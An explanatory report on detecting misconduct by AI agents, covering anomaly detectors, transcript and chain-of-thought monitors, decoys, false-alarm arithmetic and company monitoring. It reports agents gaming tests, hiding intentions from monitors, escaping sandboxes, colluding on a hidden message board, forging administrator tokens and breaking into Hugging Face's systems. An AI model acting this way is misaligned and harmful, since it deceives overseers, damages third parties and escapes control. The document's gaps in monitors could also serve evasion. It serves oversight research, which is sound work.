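Three measurements may be enough for an agent that only pays bills. For agents with more varied work, *Trajectory Guard* (Advani, 2026) trained a small neural network on 5,752 normal runs from two public collections. The network takes a description of the task and the agent's list of steps as input. An embedding model first turns each text into a list of 384 numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists.

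Advani began by averaging the lists for all the steps in a run and looking for unusual averages. This worked poorly, because one bad step among many barely changes the average. Trajectory Guard therefore keeps the steps in order. One half of the network compresses the task into 128 numbers. The other half reads the steps one after another, compresses them into 128 numbers, and tries to rebuild the original steps from those. Training minimizes

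loss = mismatch + 0.5 × rebuilding error

The mismatch is small if a task's numbers are closer to those for its own steps than to those for other tasks' steps. The rebuilding error is small if the steps follow patterns the network has often seen. The network can therefore detect both a sensible plan for the wrong task and a plan that makes no sense.

Advani reports the results as F1 scores. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged runs that really are anomalous, with recall, the share of anomalous runs that the detector flags (its detection rate):

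F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If a detector examines 100 anomalous and 100 normal runs and flags 90 of the anomalous ones and 5 of the normal ones, its precision is 0.95, its recall is 0.90 and its F1 is 0.92. A detector that flagged all 200 runs would still have an F1 of 0.67, and the averaging methods reached at most 0.69.

Trajectory Guard scored 0.88 on one collection and 0.94 on the other, and took 32 milliseconds per run. The language models Advani used as judges scored up to 0.95 but took 556 to 734 milliseconds. The speed difference matters for an agent that makes many quick calls, but hardly for one that pays a supplier once a month.

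These benchmarks are synthetic. Advani had the language model GPT-5 make the anomalous runs by inserting one to three wrong steps into normal ones, such as a search for new apps in the middle of a customer's phone-contract request. The scores therefore measure how well the network recognizes the kinds of wrong steps GPT-5 writes. On two outside collections, one of attacks and one of failures in multi-agent systems, the network flagged 86% and 92% of the runs. However, neither collection contained normal runs, so a detector that flagged everything would have scored 100%. The network also does worse on longer runs, because it compresses every run into 128 numbers. Its F1 fell from 0.96 for runs of two to five steps to 0.87 for runs of eleven or more.

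A detector that uses embeddings could easily miss the tampered invoice, in which only one number is wrong. In *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, Zavrak (2026) trained detectors on both normal and attacked MCP sessions. One detector caught 87% of the attacks that changed both a tool's input and its output, but only 37% of those that changed just the input. The 37% figure is rough because it comes from 57 attacks and one training run. According to Zavrak, replacing one value, such as a file path, changes the embedding so little that the result can look like normal variation.

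Zavrak also tested detectors that received only the names of the tools the agent called, the length of each response and a number computed from a hash of the arguments. Given one attacked and one normal session, such a detector gave the attacked one the higher score 64% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. With the full text of the calls, it did so 92% of the time. Receipts that contain only hashes, like Sello's, would therefore be of little use to this kind of detector, even though they are good evidence of what happened.

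### Profiles of tool order and behavior

If an agent follows a fixed workflow, a detector can learn that workflow. *TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) builds a profile from past tool calls, including their inputs, outputs and order. A gateway can record all of this without access to the agent's prompts or reasoning.

One of their examples is an agent at a clinic, which looks up a patient's symptoms, analyzes them and then consults the right departments. The order of the departments doesn't matter, so TraceAegis splits each run into short units:

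```
look up symptoms → analyze → orthopedics
look up symptoms → analyze → psychiatry
```

A run that consults psychiatry first gives the same two units. A language model then summarizes the conditions under which each unit occurred, such as knee or arm pain for orthopedics. TraceAegis flags a new run if it contains a unit that has not occurred before. If all the units are familiar, TraceAegis checks the run against the conditions and flags, for example, a run that sends a patient with foot pain to the ear, nose and throat department.

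Liu and colleagues tested TraceAegis on the clinic agent and on one that handles purchase requests for a car manufacturer, using 1,300 normal and 300 abnormal runs for each. With the best language model for each agent, TraceAegis reached an F1 of 0.965 for the clinic and 0.936 for purchasing. Without the profile, the same language models scored 0.850 and 0.648, so most of the gain in purchasing came from the workflow information in the profile.

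TraceAegis also did well against a technology company's security testers, who attacked an agent that looks for software vulnerabilities. In one attack, they hid instructions in a configuration file, and the agent wrote its report before running the code to verify its findings. TraceAegis flagged 132 of 140 runs with disturbed workflows, but this figure doesn't show how many ordinary runs it would have flagged.

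A profile of this kind will tend to flag harmless new ways of doing a job and miss attacks that follow the usual order of steps. In the furniture maker's case, the agent reads an email, extracts the details and pays, just as it does every month. TraceAegis would flag the payment only if its profile linked the merchant to the old account number, and then it would also flag legitimate changes of account number.

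*Agent-Sentry* (2026) adds to the profile whether each argument came from the user's request or from something the agent retrieved, and whether that source was trusted. If earlier account numbers all came from the supplier file, one from an email attachment would stand out. Agent-Sentry blocks any action that doesn't fit the known legitimate patterns, which makes it a form of default deny with rules drawn from past behavior.

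### Why agents are hard to baseline

Both learned baselines and profiles depend on normal behavior being stable enough to learn. Sommer and Paxson (2010), in *Outside the Closed World*, explained why few organizations used the many machine-learning detectors that researchers had published for computer networks. They argued that machine learning is better at recognizing things that resemble its examples than at finding attacks unlike any it has seen. A detector can safely treat everything unfamiliar as hostile only in a "closed world", where its examples cover all normal behavior, and network traffic is too varied for that. After an alarm, the operator also still has to work out whether the unusual event is an attack.

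AI agents vary even when the task is exactly the same. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, ran 19 tasks ten times on each of six models, with simulated tools that always gave the same answer to the same request. Yagubyan compared the order of tool calls in each pair of runs with this formula:

similarity = 1 − (changes needed to turn one sequence into the other) / (length of the longer sequence)

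If one run reads the invoice, checks the supplier file and pays, and another skips the check, their similarity is 1 − 1/3, or 0.67. The average similarity was 0.87. For arguments, Yagubyan divided the number of values that two runs shared by the total number of distinct values across both. Two payments with the same payee and amount but different accounts share two of four distinct values, which gives 0.5. The average similarity for arguments was 0.69, and it fell to 0.52 when the task was vague.

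Agents therefore vary most in their arguments, which is where the invoice fraud would show. Yagubyan found that this variation didn't predict failure, and that much of it was harmless rewording of searches and messages. A detector that treats every odd argument alike would flag a lot of this rewording. It would work better if it compared account numbers exactly and allowed variation in the text of an email, but somebody would have to decide which arguments matter.

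Switching to a new model can suddenly change what is normal for an agent. Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, found that average run length on a set of programming tasks differed about eightfold among models. A step limit that suits one model could therefore flag most of another model's runs.

*Cross-LLM Generalization of Behavioral Backdoor Detection in AI Agent Supply Chains* (Sanna, 2025) measured how such differences affect a detector. Sanna collected traces from agents running on six models. In half of the traces, the agent had a simulated backdoor, which is hidden behavior that a particular input triggers. Detectors trained on one model's traces were 92.7% accurate on that model but 49.2% accurate on the others, no better than random guessing. Timing was the feature that varied most between models. When Sanna trained a detector on all six models and gave it the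 model's identity as an input, its accuracy was 90.6%.

That solution requires traces from each new model, and the overseer has to know when the model changes. If an operator switches to a cheaper model without telling the overseer, the detector will use the wrong baseline. Remote attestation could help by proving which model is running, so the overseer would know which baseline to use.

New tasks cause similar trouble. Zavrak's detector without access to the text ranked sessions correctly 90% of the time when the same tasks appeared in training and testing, but only 64% of the time when the test tasks were new. It had learned which tools went with which task, which didn't help with tasks it hadn't seen. A new system prompt or an extra tool could also make a baseline out of date. AWS recommends baselines that adjust automatically as behavior changes, but a detector that keeps adjusting may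 come to treat a slow attack as normal.

Sommer and Paxson advised researchers to keep a detector's scope narrow. By that standard, the furniture maker's agent is a good candidate for a baseline because it has one job and a few tools, while a general office assistant that answers email and writes software is a poor one.

### Finding the step that went wrong

Some detectors learn what mistakes look like instead of what a particular agent normally does. *TrajAD* (Liu, Zhang et al., 2026) trained a language model to read an agent's reasoning, actions and results and identify the first wrong step. The agent can then go back to just before that step and try again.

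This training requires many runs with errors in known places. The researchers made them from 34,436 correct runs in areas such as mathematics, programming and web browsing:

1. They chose a step, preferably in the middle of the run.
2. They introduced an error there, such as a false assumption, a wrong tool call, a pointless loop or a failure to stop when the task was finished or impossible.
3. They had a language model write the rest of the run as if the agent had carried on from the error.

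The researchers had chosen the step for each error, so they knew its position without labeling anything by hand. They failed to make anomalous versions of 2,694 runs, which left 31,742 anomalous runs to pair with the originals. People who checked a sample of 500 agreed with the position of the error 94.5% of the time.

TrajAD's F1, averaged over normal and anomalous runs, was 81.8%, compared with 70.4% for the best model without this training. It identified the right step and gave a roughly correct description 53.8% of the time, while no model without this training exceeded 9.1%. An agent that relied on TrajAD would still often go back to the wrong step. TrajAD located 38.3% of the errors in tasks that involved acting in a simulated physical environment when its training included no examples of that kind.

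TrajAD was trained on agents' mistakes rather than on attacks. When the agent pays the £4,200, it reads the invoice and copies the account number correctly, so there may be no wrong step to find. Going back to an earlier step works for a draft or a database query, but it doesn't undo a payment, and the bank can't be sure of recovering the money from a criminal's account.

### AI monitors that read transcripts

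A language model can also act as a monitor without special training. It reads the agent's transcript, along with instructions that describe the agent's task and what counts as misconduct, and produces a suspicion score, often with an explanation. A score above a set threshold raises an alarm. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun et al., 2026), a survey of 90 studies, distinguishes such monitors from detectors that reduce a trace to a set of signals. A monitor keeps the context, which matters because the same action can be right for one task and wrong for another.

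Long transcripts make detection harder. According to Wang and colleagues, some designs split a transcript into parts and judge them in sequence or in a hierarchy. Others use one step to extract the relevant passages and another to make the judgment. Both approaches can miss connections between distant steps. For example, reading a file in step 3 may look harmless until the agent sends its contents to a stranger in step 90.

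The agent's written reasoning can reveal intentions that its actions don't. In *CoT Monitoring*, OpenAI researchers had GPT-4o read the reasoning of o3-mini, a stronger model, as it worked on programming tasks. GPT-4o looked for reward hacking, which means getting a good score by exploiting a loophole instead of doing the task. It detected this effectively despite being the weaker model, and the researchers found that reading the reasoning could work far better than reading only actions and outputs. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) makes the same comparison for later models.

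The advantage of monitoring an agent's reasoning is fragile. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reports that penalizing a model for "bad thoughts" during training didn't stop most of the misbehavior and taught the model to hide its intentions. A developer who uses the monitor's alarms to train the agent may therefore end up with fewer alarms but much the same behavior. Some overseers also can't see the reasoning, such as a bank that receives only a payment request.

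A monitor would need instructions that make checking the new account number against the supplier file part of the job, or enough judgment to see that it should be, to notice that the agent never did it. A monitor also reads whatever the attacker wrote. If the criminal had added a friendly note about the merchant's new bank, it might have reassured both the agent and the monitor. An attacker could also hide instructions meant for the monitor.

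A monitor's instructions usually need several rounds of testing. When the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for models that cheated in its tests, it repeatedly revised a monitor to reduce false alarms. It then compared the monitor's results with cases people had found by hand to estimate how many the monitor missed. AISI treats the monitor's counts of cheating as lower bounds.

### Decoys

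A decoy is something that looks valuable but has no use in any legitimate task. In the 1980s Clifford Stoll, who managed computers at Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory in California, made up a set of military files to keep an intruder connected long enough for investigators to trace the call. The furniture maker could put a fake banking password in a folder that its agent can read. If anyone tries to log in with that password, the bank rejects the attempt and sends an alert.

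The detector compares each submitted password with the fake one and raises an alarm if they match. It needs no baseline, and it still works when the agent's model or prompt changes. False alarms should be rare but can happen, especially if the alarm also goes off when an agent only opens the file. For example, an agent told to summarize every document in the folder would open it innocently. Trying to use the password is much stronger evidence of abnormal behavior than opening the file.

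Decoys can also reveal some actions that left no record. If the furniture maker adds a fake customer with a working email address to its customer list, any message to that address suggests somebody has copied the list, even if the agent uploaded it to a site that issues no receipts. The alarm may come weeks after the theft, and it doesn't show who was responsible.

A decoy's main weakness is that it detects only those who touch it. An attacker who already has a working credential has no reason to try another, and a capable agent may recognize a password that looks planted and leave it alone. Decoys in the furniture maker's systems would not have exposed the criminal who altered the timber merchant's invoice, because the criminal never needed to enter those systems and the agent opened only the email it was supposed to open.

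## False alarms, missed cases and what detector scores mean

Alarms from baselines and AI monitors are much less reliable than alarms from decoys, mainly because harmful sessions are rare. A detector that makes few mistakes can still raise a thousand false alarms for every real one.

### The share of alarms that are real

This share depends on the base rate, the detection rate and the false alarm rate. Call these b, d and f, and suppose that agents run N sessions. Then bN sessions are harmful, and the detector flags d × bN of them. The other (1 − b)N sessions are harmless, and the detector flags f × (1 − b)N of those. Dividing the real alarms by all the alarms cancels N and gives

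share of alarms that are real = bd / (bd + (1 − b)f)

This is a form of Bayes' rule, which here converts the probability of an alarm given misconduct into the probability of misconduct given an alarm. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) applied it to computer security. The base-rate fallacy means ignoring the base rate when judging such probabilities. The paper's first example is a medical test that is right for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has about a 1% chance of having it.

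Suppose a company's agents run 10 million sessions, of which 10 are harmful. A detector that catches 90% of harmful sessions and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones would raise 9 real alarms and about 10,000 false ones, so about 0.09% of its alarms would be real. A reviewer who spent ten minutes on each alarm would need almost 1,700 hours, most of a working year, to find the nine harmful sessions.

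| False alarm rate | False alarms | Real alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100,000 | 9 | 0.009% |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 9 | 0.09% |
| 0.01% | 1,000 | 9 | 0.9% |
| 0.001% | 100 | 9 | 8% |
| 0.00009% | 9 | 9 | 50% |

For half of the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate has to be about 9 in 10 million. Catching more of the harmful sessions hardly helps. If the detector caught all ten and still flagged 0.1% of the harmless ones, the share of alarms that are real would rise only to 0.1%.

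Axelsson's own calculation concerned a small network with a couple of dozen users and a million audit records a day. Axelsson assumed two intrusions a day, each affecting ten records. If a detector caught every intrusion and raised false alarms on 1 in 100,000 harmless records, about two-thirds of its alarms would be real. At a false alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, about 2% would be real. Axelsson expected the problem to get worse because faster computers would produce more records, while intrusions would not increase as much. That prediction fits AI agents well, since a company can run millions more sessions without any rise in the number of harmful ones.

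False alarms also cause missed cases, because reviewers stop paying attention and dismiss harmful sessions that the detector correctly flagged. Axelsson found no experiments on this effect in computer security, but studies of people who run power stations, paper mills and large ships suggested that most would lose faith in an alarm well before half of its warnings were false.

A false alarm rate is hard to interpret without knowing what counts as one case. Suppose a monitor judges each tool call separately and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless calls. If its errors are independent, a harmless session of 1,000 calls has a 63% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.999^1000). A monitor that judged whole sessions with the same 0.1% rate would wrongly flag only about one in 1,000 harmless sessions.

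The furniture maker has an easier problem because fraud is far more common among payments to new accounts than among payments in general, and there are few such payments to check. One of its six alarms about new accounts was real, and a clerk could check all six in an afternoon.

### An F1 score of 0.9

Researchers often test detectors on data in which harmful or faulty runs are common. About half the runs were anomalous in both TrajAD's data and Sanna's study of backdoors. Such tests can make a detector look much more useful than it would be in practice.

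A detector that flags 90 of 100 harmful cases and 10 of 100 harmless ones has a precision and recall of 0.9. Its F1 is therefore also 0.9, about the same as the scores of Trajectory Guard and TraceAegis. If one case in 10,000 were harmful, a million cases would include 100 harmful ones, and the detector would flag 90 of them. With its false alarm rate of 10%, it would also flag 99,990 of the 999,900 harmless cases. About 0.09% of its alarms would be real, and its F1 would be about 0.002.

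A detector that flagged 82 of the 100 harmful cases and none of the harmless ones would have the same F1 of 0.9 as this one, but it might be far more useful. A test with 100 harmless cases is too small to show whether it is. If the detector actually raised false alarms on 1% of harmless cases, it would still have a 37% chance of raising none in 100. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than 9 in 10 million, a researcher would have to run the detector on about 3.3 million harmless sessions and see no false alarms.

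Accuracy, the share of all cases that a detector judges correctly, is even less informative. If one case in 10,000 is harmful, a program that never raises an alarm is 99.99% accurate. The most useful result for someone running a detector is its detection rate at a stated, very low false alarm rate, along with the number of harmless cases tested.

### From 100,000 flags to 50 reviews

Companies with many agents filter out false alarms in stages. At frontier companies, AI agents often review the flagged cases before any person does. Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week and people review about 50 of them, according to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), which draws on the company's own reporting. The monitors flag one or two transcripts in every thousand, so people review at most about 0.0001% of the agents' activity.

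A second monitor can remove most of the false alarms. In the example with 10 million sessions, suppose it rereads the 10,009 flagged sessions and keeps 90% of the harmful ones and 1% of the harmless ones. About 8 real alarms and 100 false ones remain, so the share that are real rises from 0.09% to about 7.5%, and one person could read them all in a few days. However, the second monitor also discards about one harmful session that the first one caught. The calculation also assumes that the two monitors' mistakes are unrelated. Two similar models may well flag the same harmless sessions, in which case the second monitor removes fewer of them.

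The result depends heavily on how well the filters pick out harmful transcripts. Suppose, for illustration, that one in a million of Anthropic's transcripts is harmful and that the monitors flag 90% of those. With one flag per thousand transcripts, a week's 100,000 flags would include about 90 harmful transcripts. If staff picked 50 flags at random each week, they would see a harmful one about once every 22 weeks. The AI agents that review the flags first presumably do better than chance, but an outsider needs to know how much better.

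### What OpenAI's alert counts show

OpenAI published results from monitoring its own coding agents in March 2026. The monitor, a version of GPT-5.4, read each agent's full context, including its reasoning and tool calls. OpenAI said it covered 99.9% of internal coding traffic. Over five months, according to SecurityBrief New Zealand, it examined tens of millions of trajectories (records of single runs). About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, and many of these came from OpenAI's own tests. No real conversation triggered the highest severity level, which is for rare and serious cases such as coherent scheming, where a model consistently pursues a hidden goal.

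*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* calculates from OpenAI's reporting that the company escalated between 0.001% and 0.01% of trajectories for review, so even if every moderate alert was false, the false alarm rate at the moderate level could not have been much above 0.01%. A thousand alerts in five months is about seven a day, which a small team can read carefully.

The counts don't show how much misconduct the monitor missed. Suppose it read 20 million trajectories. If 10 were harmful and it flagged all of them, OpenAI would have seen about 1,000 alerts, almost all false or from tests. If 500 were harmful and it flagged only 10, OpenAI would have seen the same number of alerts. A company can reduce its alerts by raising the threshold, but this also makes the monitor miss more misconduct.

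The absence of an alarm is weak evidence for a related reason, which Axelsson called the base-rate fallacy in reverse. When harm is very rare, nearly every session without an alarm is harmless, however bad the detector is. In the example with 10 million sessions, 99.9999% of the unflagged sessions would be harmless even with the detector switched off. Likewise, the lack of alerts at OpenAI's highest severity level is what one would expect whether no model had schemed or one had and the monitor had failed to recognize it.

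OpenAI did offer one check on missed cases. The monitor flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported, and it found others as well. This is weak evidence that the monitor catches subtle misbehavior, because employees are more likely to notice obvious misbehavior, which is also the easiest for a monitor to catch. The result would be good evidence if the reports were a random sample of all misbehavior. For example, a monitor that caught all 30 cases in a random sample would very probably have a detection rate above 90%.

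A monitor also can't flag activity in traffic it doesn't cover. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's internal monitoring later in the year. It estimated that the system could have monitored only about 75% to 94% of the traffic from internal agents running on GPT-5.5 or models at least as capable, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026), which carries a Reuters report. This is consistent with OpenAI's 99.9%, which covered only coding traffic and dates from several months earlier, but it means the higher figure doesn't apply to all of the company's agents. OpenAI has since said that it fixed the weaknesses METR found in its production safeguards, though METR has not evaluated the fixes.

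### The incident that a first search missed

Anthropic has published a rare example of a missed case that later came to light. In several cybersecurity tests, Claude models broke into the real systems of outside organizations. Their instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how Anthropic searched for such incidents.

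The first search covered roughly 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, which Anthropic disclosed on July 30. The company had relied on an AI agent to find tests in which Claude might have had internet access, and the agent missed a set of transcripts. Staff noticed the omission in August while gathering transcripts for METR, and they found a fourth incident, from January, in the missed set.

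Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts in two stages. The first stage flagged 9.2 million (1.9%) for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed those in the second. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

Four incidents in 481 million transcripts is a base rate of about one in 120 million. Even among the transcripts that the first stage flagged, only one in 2.3 million contained an incident. People could not have read all the flagged transcripts, so Anthropic had little choice but to use a model for the second stage.

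Finding all four again is encouraging, but four cases are too few to establish a detection rate. A search that caught only half of all incidents would still find all four one time in sixteen. The incidents were also alike, since all four happened in tests from the same outside partner. A search that could find one could probably find the others, but a different kind of incident might be harder to recognize.

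The first search failed because it left out transcripts, which is another instance of the completeness problem. Improving the monitor's judgment would not have fixed this. An overseer who knows which transcripts exist and which ones a monitor has read can at least identify the ones it missed.

### Synthetic attacks

Companies can't calculate a detection rate from real misconduct because they don't know how much they have missed. They use synthetic attacks instead, which are transcripts that testers construct to contain harmful actions a misaligned model might take. Because the testers know which transcripts are harmful, they can count how many of those the monitor flags.

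The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organization, examined the published results of such tests in *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*. Offline monitoring reviews actions after agents have carried them out. As far as GovAI knows, only Anthropic and OpenAI have published information about this kind of monitoring. GovAI concludes that outsiders can't judge from this information how well either company's monitoring works overall.

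Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag synthetic attacks, but not how many of the flagged transcripts survive the later filters and reach a person. The difference could be large. A company catches a harmful session only if the monitor reads it, the monitor flags it, the filters keep it and the reviewer recognizes it:

overall detection rate = share monitored × share flagged × share kept by filters × share recognized

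Suppose these shares are 95%, 90%, 70% and 90%, each measured among the harmful sessions that passed the previous step. The company would then catch only about 54% of harmful sessions. If it published only the monitor's 90%, the figure would be correct, but readers could easily mistake it for the whole system's detection rate.

GovAI recommends that companies:

1. Report the share of model outputs that they monitor, for each type of deployment.
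2. Report the share of synthetic attacks that the monitoring system sends to human review.
3. Report the share of those that the reviewers escalate.
4. Report the time between an attack and its detection.
5. Make the synthetic attacks resemble the attacks that a real misaligned model might carry out.

The first three recommendations would supply the missing terms of the formula. To measure the third, a company would have to mix synthetic transcripts into the reviewers' normal work without telling them, since people who know they are being tested may read more carefully. If reviewers read only 50 transcripts a week, even five synthetic ones would take up a tenth of their reading. The first recommendation also has a drawback, because a future model could learn from published figures where monitoring is thin. It may be wiser to give the most detailed figures to outside evaluators in confidence.

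The fourth matters because this kind of monitoring can't prevent the action it detects. An alarm half an hour after an agent changes a file may be soon enough to restore it, but may be too late to recover a payment to a criminal. Anthropic found its fourth incident about seven months after it happened, through an investigation rather than routine monitoring. Even so, a detection rate that counted the incident as caught would hide the delay.

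The fifth recommendation is probably the hardest to follow, because nobody has a collection of real attacks by misaligned models to copy. The choice of test attacks can also change the result. *UK Institute Finds AI Safety Monitors Missed Up to 23% of Attacks* (Faisal, 2026) describes AISI research in which the same monitor missed less than 1% of harmful actions in one set of tests and 23% in another. A detection rate from synthetic attacks therefore applies only to attacks like those in the test.

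### Reviews by outsiders

Outside evaluators could check some of what companies don't publish. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that evaluators work inside a company with access to its systems. They could see which flags go to reviewers, how staff handled past flags and whether anyone read them quickly enough to prevent harm. The paper warns that the findings may soon be outdated, because companies keep changing their monitoring as they deploy new agents.

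In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment as low. In METR's review of part of that report, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with the rating as their best guess, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards. They also concluded from examples in the internal version of the report that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This supports GovAI's complaint that outsiders can't judge the monitoring from what companies publish.

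Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from the internal report, so they did not test the monitors themselves. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part of the review, but it made no redactions. METR clarified some wording and improved a method in response to Anthropic's feedback, but changed none of its conclusions. METR expects different terms for future reviews because Anthropic has announced wider access for independent evaluators.

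Even a well-measured detection rate may not hold for later models. The AISI report *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) found that many of the properties that make frontier models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. A company that tested its monitor on one model would need to test it again on the next model before relying on the same detection rate.

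## What records and alarms showed in the July 2026 OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

An incident in July 2026 tested both strategies on real misconduct by AI agents. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, an evaluation in which each agent must attack a piece of software through one specified flaw. OpenAI meant the agents to work alone and without internet access, but many cooperated, reached the internet and entered the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, in search of material that would help them cheat. According to OpenAI's technical report, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another were among those 198.

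Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted about 1,200 agents that exchanged messages without permission. About 700 of these agents joined the attack, and about 95% of those ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices and took no payment, but OpenAI gave them free use of its models and could redact non-public information.

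### One credential for many agents

OpenAI let its test agents use Artifactory, a service that stores software packages, so they could install programs without an internet connection. Many workloads used the same credential, so a valid login didn't show which agent was making the request or which task it had.

If each agent had had its own credential, Artifactory's log would have shown which agent wrote each entry. Wijk and colleagues had to work this out afterwards by matching messages to agents' transcripts. OpenAI could also have cut off one agent without disconnecting the rest, and could have noticed that hundreds of supposedly isolated agents were reading the same entries.

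Separate credentials would not have stopped the agents from misbehaving, because every agent belonged to an approved test and would have passed a check on the caller. Agents can also share credentials. On July 10, one agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials on the internet and posted them for the other agents. Anyone who used one of these credentials looked like a legitimate user to Hugging Face.

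OpenAI removed the shared credential from new workloads on July 5 and 6, after an outage. The change did not identify the callers. On July 8, an agent noted in its reasoning that it could browse Artifactory without logging in.

The agents had the same problem among themselves. They labeled their messages with nicknames that any other agent could use, and on July 13 one admitted it had accidentally posted as another and triggered an action. Some then began signing their messages cryptographically. By the end of that day, according to Wijk and colleagues, 19 agents had published public keys and sent 429 signed messages. Nothing outside the message board confirmed who had published each key. At least one agent appears to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

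### Forged administrator credentials

On July 13, agents took control of Artifactory and copied the key it uses to sign administrators' login tokens. They used the key to forge a token, which Artifactory accepted because the signature was valid. Six days later, agents running on a different internal model found the key material where the earlier agents had left it and made a new administrator token. OpenAI points out that these agents didn't need to maintain a hidden foothold, because they could produce new credentials at any time. Revoking a single token would have done little to stop them while the key was still valid.

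If a separate signing device had held the key, the agents could not have copied it or left it for others. While they controlled Artifactory, they might still have been able to ask the device to sign an administrator token, but the device would have logged the request. They would have lost the ability to request signatures once OpenAI regained control of Artifactory.

An isolated key would have made no difference on June 26, when agents first gained administrator access, because Artifactory itself issued them a validly signed token that it should have refused. A list of approved administrators, kept outside Artifactory, would have been more useful. Agents used their new access to create two administrator accounts that evening, and checking those accounts against the list would have shown that nobody had approved them. On July 20, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that models had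 created.

According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), the agents found a signing key at Hugging Face too and used it to make their own valid tokens. They also stole the credential of a shared connector that had administrator rights over several groups of servers because of a configuration error.

### Permitted calls with an unintended purpose

On May 12 an agent that needed a missing file left a note in Artifactory asking for it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and the notes became a message board. The credential OpenAI had given the agents allowed them to write files, so they didn't have to break into anything to do this. After OpenAI rebuilt Artifactory in July, agents put their messages in folder names instead.

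A signed receipt for each of these calls would have accurately shown that a workload with a valid credential created a folder in a service it was allowed to use. The checks on the caller and the kind of action would both have passed. A receipt that contained only a hash of the request would have hidden the folder's name, and therefore the message.

A stricter permission could have allowed only the packages each task required. Making Artifactory read-only might not have been enough, because Wijk and colleagues found that agents also left messages by requesting pages with invented names, which Artifactory then stored where others could see them.

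The July activity was much easier to catch with anomaly detection. Within three hours of the first message on the main July board, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By July 20, that part of Artifactory contained about 20 million files and folders. About 1.2 million of them belonged to messages, and in a sample of the rest, fewer than 5% looked like ordinary use. A count of new folders per hour would probably have raised an alarm. However, agents had been leaving notes since May, so a detector that learned its baseline in June might have treated some of this traffic as normal.

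### Four warnings at OpenAI

OpenAI's staff had four chances to notice what the agents were doing:

| Date | Warning | What staff found | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around May 26 | An internal team saw unusual behavior | An agent was using the message board, and there had been forbidden internet access | OpenAI's report describes no response |
| June 27 | Alert about a port sweep, in which a program tries many network connections | An ExploitGym run was using Artifactory as a message board and a route into the network | On-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop |
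| July 5 | Alert after heavy agent activity made Artifactory unavailable | Someone had administrator-level control of Artifactory | They took it offline, revoked credentials and rebuilt it |
| July 19 | Alert about unusual identity-related calls | The activity came from ExploitGym runs | They stopped the runs and, the next day, found the link to Hugging Face |

The June 27 case was mainly a failure to act. The monitoring tool raised an alarm, and responders traced it to the right evaluation and recognized the message board, but the run continued. Responders also missed that agents had gained administrator access the evening before, which OpenAI didn't discover until July 5.

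The response on July 5 was fast, with a rebuilt Artifactory online about five and a half hours after responders opened the incident. But the alarm went off only because the agents overloaded the service, and quieter agents might have kept their access for longer. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or understand the significance of the agents' communication. Responders had identified the board eight days earlier, so the company already had this information but failed to pass it on. Cybersecurity evaluations resumed on July 7, and a new board appeared the next day.

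The main detection failure came between July 8 and July 13, when agents reached the internet, entered Hugging Face's systems and stole the signing key. OpenAI's account mentions no alert from those six days.

The alert at 12:03 UTC on July 19 concerned attacks on OpenAI's own infrastructure, and staff at first had no reason to connect it with Hugging Face. Responders began stopping the evaluation at 17:37. In between, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's monitoring tool. Leaving agents running during an investigation gives them time to interfere with the tools used to investigate them.

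### How Hugging Face noticed

Hugging Face found the intrusion before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, credits an anomaly detection system that uses language models to sort through security signals. The signals revealed the attack in combination, though none did alone. SANS, a security training organization, describes the early signs as low-confidence probes that each fell below the threshold for escalation.

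Combining weak signals can make false alarms much rarer. If four independent signals each appeared on 1% of ordinary days, all four would appear together on one ordinary day in 100 million. Real signals are often related, since a routine software update can set off several at once, so all four would coincide more often than that.

The alarm still didn't reach people quickly enough. According to Tech Trenches' *The Guardrail Is Now Part of the Attack*, the system connected the signals but failed to alert the on-call team. noze reports instead that the signals were not connected during the attack. The agents first extracted secrets from Hugging Face's production systems early on Saturday, July 11, and their last recorded action came about 58 hours later, after the security team had cut off their access. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within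 minutes on any day of the week.

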